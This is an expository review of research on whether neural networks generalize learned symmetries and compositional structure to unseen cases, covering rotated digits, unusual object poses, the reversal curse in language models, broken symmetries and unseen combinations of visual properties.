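Making poses of the same class more similar can also correct the prediction. If the same-class similarity rises to 0.9 while the cross-class similarity stays at 0.6, the error falls from 3.02 to 0.26. At a same-class similarity of 1, $\lambda_1$ is zero, its inverse is infinite and the error is zero. An architecture with the symmetry built in achieves this because its kernel treats all poses of a picture as identical.

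In the theory, a network succeeds on a missing pose when it has seen similar poses of the same object and other classes look different enough. The symmetry doesn't transfer from one class to another.

### How far the theory reaches

Real digits don't interleave evenly, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities along each diagonal to make the matrix circulant. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error across many pairs of digits and qualitatively matched the errors of ordinary trained perceptrons.

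They extended it to all ten digits, with 13 handwritten examples of each, by combining the errors for pairs of digits. The predicted accuracy and the accuracy of a trained perceptron rose similarly with the number of angles. Neither curve had a sudden jump that might suggest the network had learned the rotational symmetry.

A convolutional network that averages each filter's response over the whole picture did better than expected, making only small errors on missing rotations even though its design guarantees invariance only to shifts. Perin and Deny cannot fully explain this, but they suggest that rotated copies of a digit share local features. Similarity in the theory means similarity according to the kernel, which for such a network can be very different from similarity between pixels, so a forecaster who measures only the distance between pictures would miss the difference.

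The theory also assumes a fixed kernel, whereas the kernels of practical networks change during training. Perin and Deny leave open the possibility that networks that learn new features could also learn a symmetry. *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jacot, Choi and Wen, 2024) showed that deep networks can learn symmetries in another sense. It considered tasks in which a smooth function first reduces the input to a few numbers, discarding differences that don't matter, and a second function computes the answer from those numbers. Deep networks can learn such tasks from far fewer examples than kernel methods need. But the guarantee concerns average error on new examples from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover a pose that is missing from a class's training examples.

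In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that some networks can extend a symmetry to cases they have not seen. They trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional objects, each given as a set of points with coordinates. They used only small rotations, shifts or changes of scale in training, then tested on larger ones. The transformers stayed approximately invariant well outside the training range. DeepSets, a simpler network for sets of points, did little better than guessing on the larger shifts.

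They also identified a mechanism for rotations. A transformer's attention depends on scores of the form $x_i^\top Bx_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ represent two points and $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them, and rotation changes neither. After training with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention patterns on new objects hardly changed under rotation.

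So a standard architecture can extend a symmetry when its inputs make the unchanging quantities easy to compute. Quantities that rotation leaves unchanged are harder to compute from pixels. Unlike the networks in the digit experiment, the transformers also trained on transformed copies of every class. Santos-Escriche and colleagues therefore tested whether invariance extends to larger transformations, but not whether it transfers from one class to another. Even in their setting, transformations that distort angles, such as shears, needed many more training copies than others and still gave lower accuracy.

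Designers can also give a network a component for transformations without specifying everything it does. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) describes networks with operators that act on their internal representations. Their accuracy on shifted MNIST digits stayed nearly constant for shifts outside the training range, even when the network learned the operator from data.

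### When every class appears in every pose

Engineers often add transformed copies of all their training pictures, a practice known as data augmentation. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) studied ensembles, which average the predictions of networks with different random starting parameters. They proved that an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if every training picture appears in every pose. This holds for any input, including one unlike anything in the training data, although the individual networks are not equivariant.

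Their result is consistent with the digit experiment and uses the same kernel theory. Rotating a new picture by 45 degrees changes its similarities to the training pictures just as rotating the entire training set 45 degrees the other way would. If the training set is complete, that rotation only reorders it, so the prediction stays the same. If the upright 5s are missing, the rotation moves the gap to a different angle, and the prediction can change.

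An equivariant ensemble will give every pose of an unfamiliar object the same label, but that label may be wrong. The theorem holds even before training starts, when the ensemble has learned nothing.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the theorem to finite-width networks trained on randomly transformed examples. The result requires conditions on the architecture and the starting parameters. It applies to the average over all possible starting parameters, which a real ensemble of a few networks can only approximate.

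For forecasting, whether the training data shows the symmetry in every class matters more than how much data there is. A developer who augments every class with rotations has good reason to expect consistent answers under rotation, but if only some classes are rotated, there is much less reason to expect this for the others, even with many rotated examples.

### Objects in unusual poses

Large models train on billions of pictures, but photographs rarely show a lawnmower from below. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on computer-generated pictures, without backgrounds, of 51 kinds of object. Each question offered two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

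| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---:|---:|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat biased against networks. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. On the other 51, the five vision networks averaged 80%, which was still well below the nearly perfect human score.

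More data alone didn't close the gap. The best of the five networks was trained on 3.6 billion pictures and scored 70.1% on unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding flat rotations of pictures to the training data helped networks handle such rotations, but helped much less when the object itself turned in three dimensions. This fits the theory, since rotating a photograph of a chair never reveals its underside.

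The Gemini models are the exception. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, may be able to reconsider a picture in light of the two labels. Gemini's training data might also have included more unusual views. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so Gemini's success isn't clear evidence that a model had learned the symmetry. The Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models in the table date from 2024, and the five vision networks are older, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

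A later test, *RotBench* (2025), measured whether models could identify how far a photograph had been rotated. All the models could tell when a photograph was upright, and the leading proprietary models could usually tell when one was upside down, but every model had difficulty distinguishing 90-degree rotations from 270-degree ones. A model with a completely invariant internal representation would name every object correctly but fail RotBench, because the task requires sensitivity to rotation.

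*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, reports that rotating pictures made the descriptions by Google's open model Gemma-3 unstable and sometimes contradictory. As before, supplying the missing poses corrected the failures, this time through further training on rotated pictures.

### The reversal curse

Facts in language have a similar symmetry. "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" express the same marriage, so the two sentences form a small orbit. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal must replace the relation with its inverse, here "husband" with "wife", as well as swap the names.

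In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on a fact in the form "A is B" often failed to complete "B is A". They called this the reversal curse. Models are much better at reversing a fact that appears in the prompt than one they learned in training.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, ran an experiment closely resembling the digit experiment. They used an artificial dataset that Lampinen and colleagues created in 2025, with 20,000 facts built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Models trained from scratch saw 19,800 of these facts in both directions and the other 200 only forwards. Those that learned by predicting the next word scored near 0% on the 200 missing reversals, so seeing thousands of facts in both directions had not led them to reverse the rest.

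Training a model to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides raised the score to 100%. But when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first entity in a fact, so the model never had to predict it, the score fell to 0%. Even in the successful models, the representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. This method seems to work by training the model on the missing direction itself, much as augmentation supplies a missing pose.

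Models that fail in this way can still learn what inverse relations mean. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the meaning of a relation from the order of the words. They trained small models on invented people, some of whom appeared only in sentences like "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the answer, B, still comes after A, as in training. With suitable amounts of data, the models answered over 95% of such questions correctly. The models did far worse when the question named B and the answer was A. For facts about jobs, which appeared in both orders during training, the gap between the two orders nearly disappeared.

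Zhu and colleagues also found a sudden improvement, which the digit experiment did not. They gave models prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", using people who never appeared in training. GPT-2, an early language model, completed under 40% correctly after further training on 30,000 invented groups of people, but about 99% after 50,000. More varied text also helped models trained from scratch on 10,000 groups, whose accuracy rose from 13.5% with one version of each group's text to 95% with ten. Zhu and colleagues caution that a model might complete such short prompts by matching names, without fully learning the relation. Even so, these models reliably applied a rule to new people, which is more than the digit networks achieved.

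Researchers have found several ways to reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversals. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the failure to inconsistent representations of the same concept in different roles, and overcame it by changing the model's design, without special augmentation. But *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) notes that changes to training tend to fix individual failures, such as reversal, rather than the wider tendency to learn facts without their consequences. Giving a model access to the words on both sides doesn't fully solve the problem either, according to the research reviewed in *Factual Access States in Diffusion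 Language Models* (2026).

The problem persists in larger pretrained models. *Distilling Directional Verification* (Seo and Lim, 2026) tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on real parents and children. The models struggled to name a child when given the parent, but they could often recognize the correct pair. In one test, the models' probabilities were used to choose a child from a list of 64 candidates. Using the probability of the parent's name given each child's name picked a correct child 88% of the time. Using the probability of each child's name given the parent's, corrected for how common the names were, picked a correct child 73% of the time.

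The better direction depended on which person was famous. Scoring from parent to child worked better when the parent was the famous one, probably because text about a famous person usually starts with that person and mentions relatives afterwards. Knowing the order in which a model's training text usually presents a fact therefore helps predict which questions the model will fail.

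## What happens when an assumed symmetry fails?

Networks that must learn a symmetry from examples often fail to apply it to new cases. Engineers can avoid this by building the symmetry into the network or by augmenting the training data. The network then gives the same or nearly the same answer to all inputs related by the symmetry, whether or not the symmetry actually holds.

### What a real symmetry buys

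Suppose a task has a symmetry with $|G|$ transformations, none of which changes the correct answer. Each labelled example then also gives the answer for its transformed copies. Theories of kernel methods predict that a learner with the symmetry built in needs about $|G|$ times fewer examples.

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested this on a ring with $n$ evenly spaced petals. The task was to predict whether a point lies in a petal or in a gap, and turning the ring by one $n$th of a circle leaves the pattern unchanged. Adly measured how many examples each network needed to reach 80% accuracy, for values of $n$ from 1 to 12. According to the theory, doubling $n$ should double the advantage of the network with the symmetry built in. The main estimate was that the advantage grew by a factor of about 2.4 with each doubling, but the more cautious of two error ranges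 included no growth, and a repeat with more closely spaced training-set sizes was inconclusive.

A network that averaged its output over the right number of rotations, but at the wrong angles, did worse than a network with no built-in symmetry. A network trained with data augmentation exactly matched one with the symmetry built in, but only if it also averaged its answers over rotated copies of each test point.

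Enforcing a symmetry can limit what a small network can represent, even when the symmetry is correct. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) constructs an invariant function that a one-neuron network fits better without the symmetry constraint than with it. Making the constrained network larger can compensate for this limitation.

### Two ways for a symmetry to fail

In many typefaces, a half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, so the correct answer changes. Researchers call this functional symmetry breaking. An upside-down coffee mug is still a mug, but photographs usually show mugs upright. This is distributional symmetry breaking, in which the answer stays the same but some orientations are more common than others. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mugs with baseballs, which appear in photographs at every angle.

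The boundary between the two depends on how similar the transformed cases look. Lawrence and colleagues count handwritten 6s and 9s as distributional because networks can tell them apart with high accuracy. On that view, an upside-down 6 is a rare kind of 6 that resembles a 9. This view fails if a typeface makes an upside-down 6 identical to a 9, because the same picture would need two labels.

If changing an input's orientation changes the correct answer, an invariant network must make errors, however much data it trains on. If it changes only how common the input is, invariance doesn't force any errors, but it prevents the network from using orientation as a clue.

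### The cost when the answer changes

Suppose the ten digits are equally common and rotating a 6 by a half-turn makes it identical to a 9. A rotation-invariant classifier must give a 6 and the matching 9 the same label, so at least one of the two labels is wrong. 6s and 9s together make up 20% of cases, so the classifier mislabels at least 10% of all cases.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved the general rule. The best an invariant classifier can do is to give each orbit its most common label. When the inputs are discrete, this means

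$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\sum_{O}\Big[P(O)-\max_y P(O,y)\Big],$$

where $P(O)$ is the probability of orbit $O$ and $P(O,y)$ is the probability of a case in that orbit with correct label $y$.

The bound depends on the frequencies. If 6s make up 15% of cases and 9s make up 5%, the best invariant classifier labels both "6" and errs on 5%. If the frequencies later swap, that classifier errs on 15%, while an invariant classifier that labels both "9" would err on 5%. The theorem assumes the distribution stays the same after training, so it doesn't cover this extra error.

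Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits, using a network invariant to quarter-turns and mirror reflections. The network reached 92.5% accuracy, slightly above the theoretical ceiling of 90%, while an ordinary convolutional network reached 96.6%. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from two digits, as the invariant network recognized 63% of 6s and 76% of 9s. Wang and colleagues suggest that it exceeded the ceiling because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts.

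On handwritten digits, the same network also had trouble with other pairs. Its accuracy on 2s was 91.8%, compared with 98.6% for the ordinary network, and it also did worse on 4s, 5s and 7s. A vertical flip can make a handwritten 2 look like a 5, and a quarter-turn followed by a flip can make a 4 look like a 7. Checking only 6s and 9s would have missed these failures.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

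A symmetry can hold for some inputs and fail for others. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, introduced three categories for the match between a network's symmetry and the task's, and the 2023 theory applies them to each input and transformation separately. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of input $x$, $f(x)$ its correct label and $gx$ its transformed version. For an invariant network and an input that can occur, the categories are:

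| Type | Condition | Digit under a half-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $p(gx)>0$ and $f(gx)=f(x)$ | 0 |
| Incorrect | $p(gx)>0$ and $f(gx)\neq f(x)$ | 6 |
| Extrinsic | $p(gx)=0$ | 4 |

An upside-down 0 is still a 0, an upside-down 6 is a 9, and an upside-down 4 doesn't occur in the data.

Where equivariance is correct, an equivariant model that is right on one input is also right on the rest of that input's orbit. The model must make errors where equivariance is incorrect, and the formula above gives their minimum rate.

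A transformed case is extrinsic if it lies outside the training distribution. The symmetry constraint still fixes the network's output for such a case, but the training distribution doesn't determine whether that output is right. For example, a mirror-invariant network that learns to recognize stop signs and left-turn signs will label a right-turn sign "left turn", and tests on the original two kinds of sign can't reveal the error. The same invariance would be harmless for a mirrored photograph of a cat.

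Extrinsic equivariance can also help or harm a network on its original task. In the 2022 experiments, a network received two pictures of three toy ducks and estimated how far the ducks had turned, in steps of 45 degrees. When the camera pointed down at an angle, rotating the picture was not the same as rotating the ducks, and it produced pictures outside the training distribution. A network invariant to picture rotations still outperformed an ordinary one, especially with few training examples, because the imposed symmetry was close enough to the real one to be useful.

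Wang and colleagues also made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the labeled turn direction whenever the yellow duck was left of the orange one. Reversal doesn't affect turns of 0 or 180 degrees, which are two of the eight possibilities. For the other six, half the labels in each orbit conflict with the other half. A network that assumes the symmetry can therefore reach an accuracy of at most $0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5=62.5\%$. Its measured accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

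In one of the 2023 experiments, extrinsic equivariance hurt performance. A simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. A network with mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

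### A test for uneven frequencies

Lawrence and colleagues devised a test for distributional symmetry breaking that needs no labels. They randomly split a dataset in half, apply a random transformation to each example in one half, and train a small network to tell the halves apart. The score is the network's accuracy on new examples. For continuous rotations, it ranges from about 50% when all orientations are equally common to nearly 100% when every object has one standard orientation. For quarter-turns the maximum is 87.5%, because a quarter of the examples in the transformed half are rotated by zero degrees and so stay unchanged.

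The scores were high for every standard benchmark examined. MNIST's handwritten digits came close to the 87.5% maximum. ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional models of everyday objects, scored about 94–97%, and QM9, a collection of small molecules, scored 98.3%. A molecule's orientation has no chemical meaning, but the software that generated QM9 can align molecules by default.

The test also works for other symmetries. Crystal descriptions written for a language model must list the atoms in some order, although the order has no physical meaning. A classifier could tell shuffled lists from the originals 95% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the atoms during training made the language model worse at generating crystals, and hidden ordering conventions could explain why.

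A high score doesn't settle whether augmentation will hurt. The table shows accuracy with and without random rotations, in training and in testing.

| Training | MNIST, original | MNIST, rotated | ModelNet40, original | ModelNet40, rotated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No rotations | 98.8% | 40.7% | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| Random rotations | 97.6% | 97.6% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

On ModelNet40, augmentation lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points if new objects have the usual orientations and raises it by 45 if they don't. A developer who looks only at the original test set would choose the network trained without augmentation, which fails on rotated objects.

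For molecules, augmentation usually helped or did little harm even on the original test set. On QM7b, another collection of molecules, it roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment, which describes how charge is distributed within a molecule.

One of the two explanations Lawrence and colleagues offer for the difference is that orientation may help to predict the label in one dataset but not in another. To test this, they compared predictions made from orientation alone with predictions made after random rotation. Using orientation raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 8.9% to 12.5%, but reduced the error on QM9 by only a few percent. Their theory of linear regression gives a similar result. When there are more features than examples, augmentation can hurt even if the correct answer is perfectly invariant, because it prevents the learner from using a feature that varies with orientation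 but correlates with the answer.

The other explanation combines symmetry with locality. Whole QM9 molecules have a standard orientation, but small groups of atoms within them point in many directions, and the test's score for these groups was only 65.9%. A network that treats such a group the same way whichever direction it points may learn more from each molecule. Lawrence and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not shown that it causes the benefit.

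### A simulation with an adjustable break

Real datasets rarely let researchers control how badly a symmetry fails. Hongbo Wang's *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (June 2026) used a simulation to vary both the degree of failure and the amount of data. Two networks learned to predict how a three-dimensional cloud of points would respond to an action. One was equivariant under rotation, and the other was an ordinary network with about seven times as many parameters. Both trained only on orientations within a 90-degree range around one axis.

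If the simulated world is exactly symmetric, the equivariant network's error must be the same at every orientation. Let $F(x)$ be its prediction for situation $x$ and $y$ the true outcome. Rotating the situation by $g$ rotates both, and rotation preserves lengths:

$$\|F(gx)-gy\|=\|g(F(x)-y)\|=\|F(x)-y\|.$$

The error is therefore equal across orientations, but it need not be small.

Wang broke the symmetry by adding a contraction along one fixed direction. Rotating the situation then no longer simply rotates the true outcome, so the equation stops applying. The equivariant network also can't represent the contraction, because its design treats all directions the same.

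The table gives the errors across all rotations. An error of 1 is no better than predicting that nothing will change.

| Strength of break | Training examples | Equivariant network | Ordinary network |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32 | 0.796 | 1.700 |
| 0 | 512 | 0.438 | 2.252 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| 0.8 | 512 | 0.836 | 0.943 |

With exact symmetry and 512 examples, the ordinary network's error was about five times the equivariant network's. When the symmetry was broken most strongly, it was only 13% larger. The equivariant network got worse because it couldn't represent the contraction. The contraction follows the same rule at every orientation, so the ordinary network could learn it from the training range and improved.

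The equivariant network had lower error than the ordinary network in 24 of the 25 combinations of break strength and number of examples. The exception was strength 0.8 with 256 examples, but when that combination was repeated with ten training runs instead of five, the equivariant network had slightly lower error. Within the training range, however, the ordinary network did better at every break strength.

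These were laptop-scale experiments in an artificial world, and with five runs per combination, no single comparison was statistically significant. The equivariant network's advantage also depends on how the ordinary network is trained. When the symmetry was exact, the ordinary network's error across all rotations fell to roughly 0.6 with longer training and about 2,000 examples, but rose to 0.96 with 8,192 examples from the same narrow range. When Wang added rotated copies of the examples, its error approached that of the equivariant network and eventually fell below it. The advantage is therefore largest when the training data cover few orientations and are not augmented with rotated copies.

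A companion paper, *Certified World Models* (2026), found a much earlier crossover in a different simulation, of an object moving in a bowl. When the bowl was round, the equivariant network's error outside the training range was 68 to 320 times smaller than the baseline's. Making the bowl steeper in one direction broke the symmetry, and the equivariant network's error grew smoothly as the asymmetry increased. It lost its lead once the measured asymmetry reached about 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the training run. A small asymmetry therefore need not ruin a forecast, but the tolerable amount has to be measured for each task.

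### Could the model detect the failure?

A network can limit the damage from a failed symmetry if it is less confident on the affected cases. A fully invariant classifier can't do this, because it is equally confident on every input in an orbit. In the earlier example, the typeface makes 6 and 9 half-turns of each other, and 6s are three times as common in training. The best invariant classifier calls both "6" with 75% confidence, which matches how often it is right on the training data. If all of these digits are 9s in the new setting, the classifier is always wrong on them but still 75% confident.

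Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* by measuring calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On artificial data designed to expose the effect, an incorrect symmetry raised the gap to as much as 25 percentage points. They also found that an incorrect symmetry can cause a model's own errors to be counted as noise in the data. A user might then conclude that the cases are inherently ambiguous, when a network without the constraint could tell them apart. Even a correct symmetry did not reliably improve calibration. On photographs of galaxies, which have no preferred direction, building stronger rotational symmetry into the model improved accuracy but not calibration.

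Detecting the failure therefore requires something outside the invariant network. A separate classifier that is sensitive to orientation could compare new inputs with the training data and raise an alarm if upside-down objects start to appear. This would catch a change in how often each orientation appears, but not necessarily a change in the correct labels. In a dataset with equal numbers of 6s and 9s that are exact half-turns of each other, a half-turn leaves the distribution unchanged. The test of Lawrence and colleagues would score 50%, which indicates perfect symmetry, even though an invariant classifier would get half the labels wrong.

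To predict how such a network will behave in a new setting, one must therefore know which transformations leave the correct answer unchanged there. For rotated molecules, this follows from physics. For traffic signs or handwriting, it depends on human conventions, and checking it requires labelled examples of the transformed cases.

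## Do networks combine familiar parts in new ways?

Compositional structure links unseen cases to familiar ones through shared parts, whereas a symmetry links them through a transformation such as a rotation. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but a learner that handles colour and shape separately has only 20 things to learn. With six properties that each take ten values, such a learner has 60 things to learn, while the number of combinations rises to a million. A training set is unlikely to contain all of them, so this structure should help most with cases the network has never seen.

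For that to work, the network must represent the parts separately and learn the rule for combining them. A network that stores "red square" as one pattern can't reuse what it learned about squares when a blue square appears. The rule must also hold for the new combination, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, the rule that a described lion is still a lion holds for "brown lion" but fails for "stone lion", which is a statue.

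### The random hierarchy model

Real pictures and sentences have no agreed list of parts, so researchers often study composition in artificial data. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, a grammar that turns a label into a string of symbols. A rule replaces the label with $s$ symbols, further rules replace each of those with $s$ more, and so on for $L$ levels, which produces a string of $s^L$ symbols. The network must recover the label from this string. Every symbol has $m$ possible replacements, all equally likely. The researchers draw the rules at random once and then keep them fixed. No two symbols share a replacement, so each string has only one possible label.

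Suppose $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=3$, with four labels, and four possible symbols at each level. Each label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. This takes seven replacements, each with four options, so each label can produce $4^7=16{,}384$ strings. The four labels together produce 65,536, which is every possible eight-symbol string from an alphabet of four.

Cagnetta and colleagues use the word "synonyms" for the $m$ replacements of one symbol, because exchanging them never changes the label. A learner that has learned which pairs are synonyms can replace each pair with a single symbol. Repeating this shortens the string from eight symbols to four, then to two, and finally to the label.

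The training data doesn't include the intermediate symbols, but a learner can still group synonymous pairs by how often they occur with each label. For any given label, two synonymous pairs in the same position occur equally often, while other pairs usually don't. The learner needs enough examples to tell these differences from chance.

In the experiments, deep convolutional networks needed about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of labels. Networks with two layers needed a fixed share of all possible strings, a number that grows roughly as $m^{s^L}$. Leaving out constant factors, the example above gives

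$$m^L=4^3=64 \qquad\text{against}\qquad m^{s^L}=4^8=65{,}536 .$$

With the factor for four labels included, the estimate for deep networks is 256 examples, or about 0.4% of the strings.

Cagnetta and colleagues also exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how much the networks' representations changed. The exchange stopped affecting the representations at about the training-set size the networks needed to learn the task. Deep networks whose internal features barely change during training, as Perin and Deny's kernel theory assumes, needed exponentially many examples even when their architecture matched the grammar. So on this task, the advantage comes from learning new features as well as from depth.

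Theorists have proved only the deep-network half of this comparison. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, showed that a deep convolutional network can learn such a grammar from roughly $m^L$ examples. Their proof requires that the network's layout matches the grammar, that it trains one layer at a time, and that pairs that aren't synonyms have clearly different label statistics. The figure for shallow networks is still a conjecture, supported by experiments and a heuristic argument. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, studied the wider class of compositionally sparse functions. They proved bounds on the number of examples needed, and these bounds depend on how many inputs each part has rather than on the total number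 of inputs.

All these results come from testing on the training distribution. After 256 examples, more than 65,000 strings are still unseen, so nearly every test string is new. But the training strings are a random sample, which doesn't systematically exclude any pair of parts that can occur together. The results don't cover training sets in which two particular parts never occur together.

### Consistency over longer ranges

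In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on strings from the same grammar, then checked which rules the generated strings obeyed. The models learned the rules for neighbouring symbols first and the rules for larger groups later. The number of examples needed to obey the rules at level $\ell$ grew as $m^{\ell+1}$, so with $m=4$ each further level needs about four times as much data. A model trained on too little data produces strings that are correct in every short stretch but don't fit together as a whole.

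Models trained on real data learned in the same order. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on web text. After $10^8$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it produced jumbled text. After $10^9$, it put words together correctly over short stretches, and after $10^{10}$, its sentences stayed coherent for longer. Words also depended on each other statistically over longer distances. An image model progressed from textures to broad areas of colour, then to object-like parts and finally to whole scenes.

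Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics recombine only small pieces of pictures. A model that has learned the higher levels can recombine larger pieces, so the amount of training helps predict the scale at which its mistakes will appear. But more training helps only while the model is still generalizing. Marion and Wu found that a model eventually memorizes its training pictures if it keeps training on the same ones. In the grammar experiments with a fixed dataset, Favero and colleagues stopped training before memorization began.

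### Withholding combinations on purpose

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ran the stricter test. They chose two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape, and gave each $n$ possible values. They trained networks on only $k$ of the $n$ combinations containing each value and tested them on the rest. With $n=3$ and $k=2$, a network trains on six of the nine combinations and must name both values in the other three.

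In that setting, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, was almost perfect on the combinations it had seen. Uselis and colleagues report that its accuracy dropped by 27–95% on combinations it had not seen, although in every dataset the drop was only 3–17% for at least one property. These results somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers picked the version of each network that scored best on the test itself.

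With coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to below the one third expected from guessing. In training, each colour appears with every digit except one, and the test pairs the colour with that missing digit. A network that uses colour as a clue would therefore rule out the correct answer, which may explain the low accuracy.

More pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. With $n=3$ and $k=1$, Uselis and colleagues increased the training set fourfold, for example from 7,500 to 30,000 pictures, but accuracy still dropped by 60–80%. Any learner would struggle at $k=1$, because each colour appears with only one shape, as in the earlier example of red squares and blue circles. The failures at $k=2$ are better evidence of a weakness in the networks, because colour alone no longer determines shape.

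More varied combinations did help, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same. Accuracy rose when Uselis and colleagues added values while leaving out one combination per value, and when they increased $k$ with the number of values fixed. Once training covered more than about three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets.

### Additive representations

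The networks that succeeded represented pictures in a simple way. Let $z(c,s)$ be the representation of a picture with colour $c$ and shape $s$. It is additive if

$$z(c,s)=u_c+v_s ,$$

where $u_c$ is a list of numbers that depends only on the colour and $v_s$ one that depends only on the shape. Three combinations then determine a fourth:

$$z(\text{blue},\text{square})=z(\text{blue},\text{circle})+z(\text{red},\text{square})-z(\text{red},\text{circle}).$$

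A network trained only on red squares and blue circles has seen two of the three combinations on the right, but not the red circle.

In an additive representation, changing the colour shifts the representation of every shape by the same amount, so a classifier can learn to ignore the shift. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are then enough to train a linear classifier (one that takes weighted sums of the network's activity) to classify all the others correctly. The proof assumes that the colour and shape vectors are as independent of one another as possible. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would be enough to classify all 100 correctly.

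Networks trained from scratch, by contrast, needed many combinations to develop an additive representation in the first place. When training covered less than a tenth of the combinations, the networks' activity didn't reliably distinguish the individual values. When it covered about a quarter, a classifier trained on every combination could identify both properties from this activity, but the representation was still far from additive. It became strongly additive only when training covered more than about three quarters of the combinations.

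Pretraining on other pictures can supply part of the structure. Uselis and colleagues tested large pretrained networks, including CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. With two combinations per value, the best of these networks exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every dataset, but none did so on every property.

The same three researchers later asked whether success requires an additive representation. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), they considered linear classifiers that train on any permitted selection of combinations, get all the others right, and assign the same probabilities whichever selection they trained on. They proved that when each property has two values, the representation must be additive and the directions for different properties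 must be at right angles. They call the strict requirement of identical probabilities an idealization, so a network that succeeds less consistently could work in some other way.

Existing models partly meet the condition. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models, additive parts explained about 40–60% of the relevant variation in the representations. Models with more additive representations were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This correlation fits the theory but doesn't prove that additivity caused the higher accuracy.

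### New combinations and new values

Drawing a new combination could be harder than recognizing one. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple drawings, specifying properties such as size and position directly. For each pair of properties, the table shows how accurately the models drew one of the two in combinations missing from training.

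| Pair | Property scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The combination of shape and count is the exception. At 75% coverage, the objects in most of these drawings touched, and the scoring program treated touching objects as a single object.

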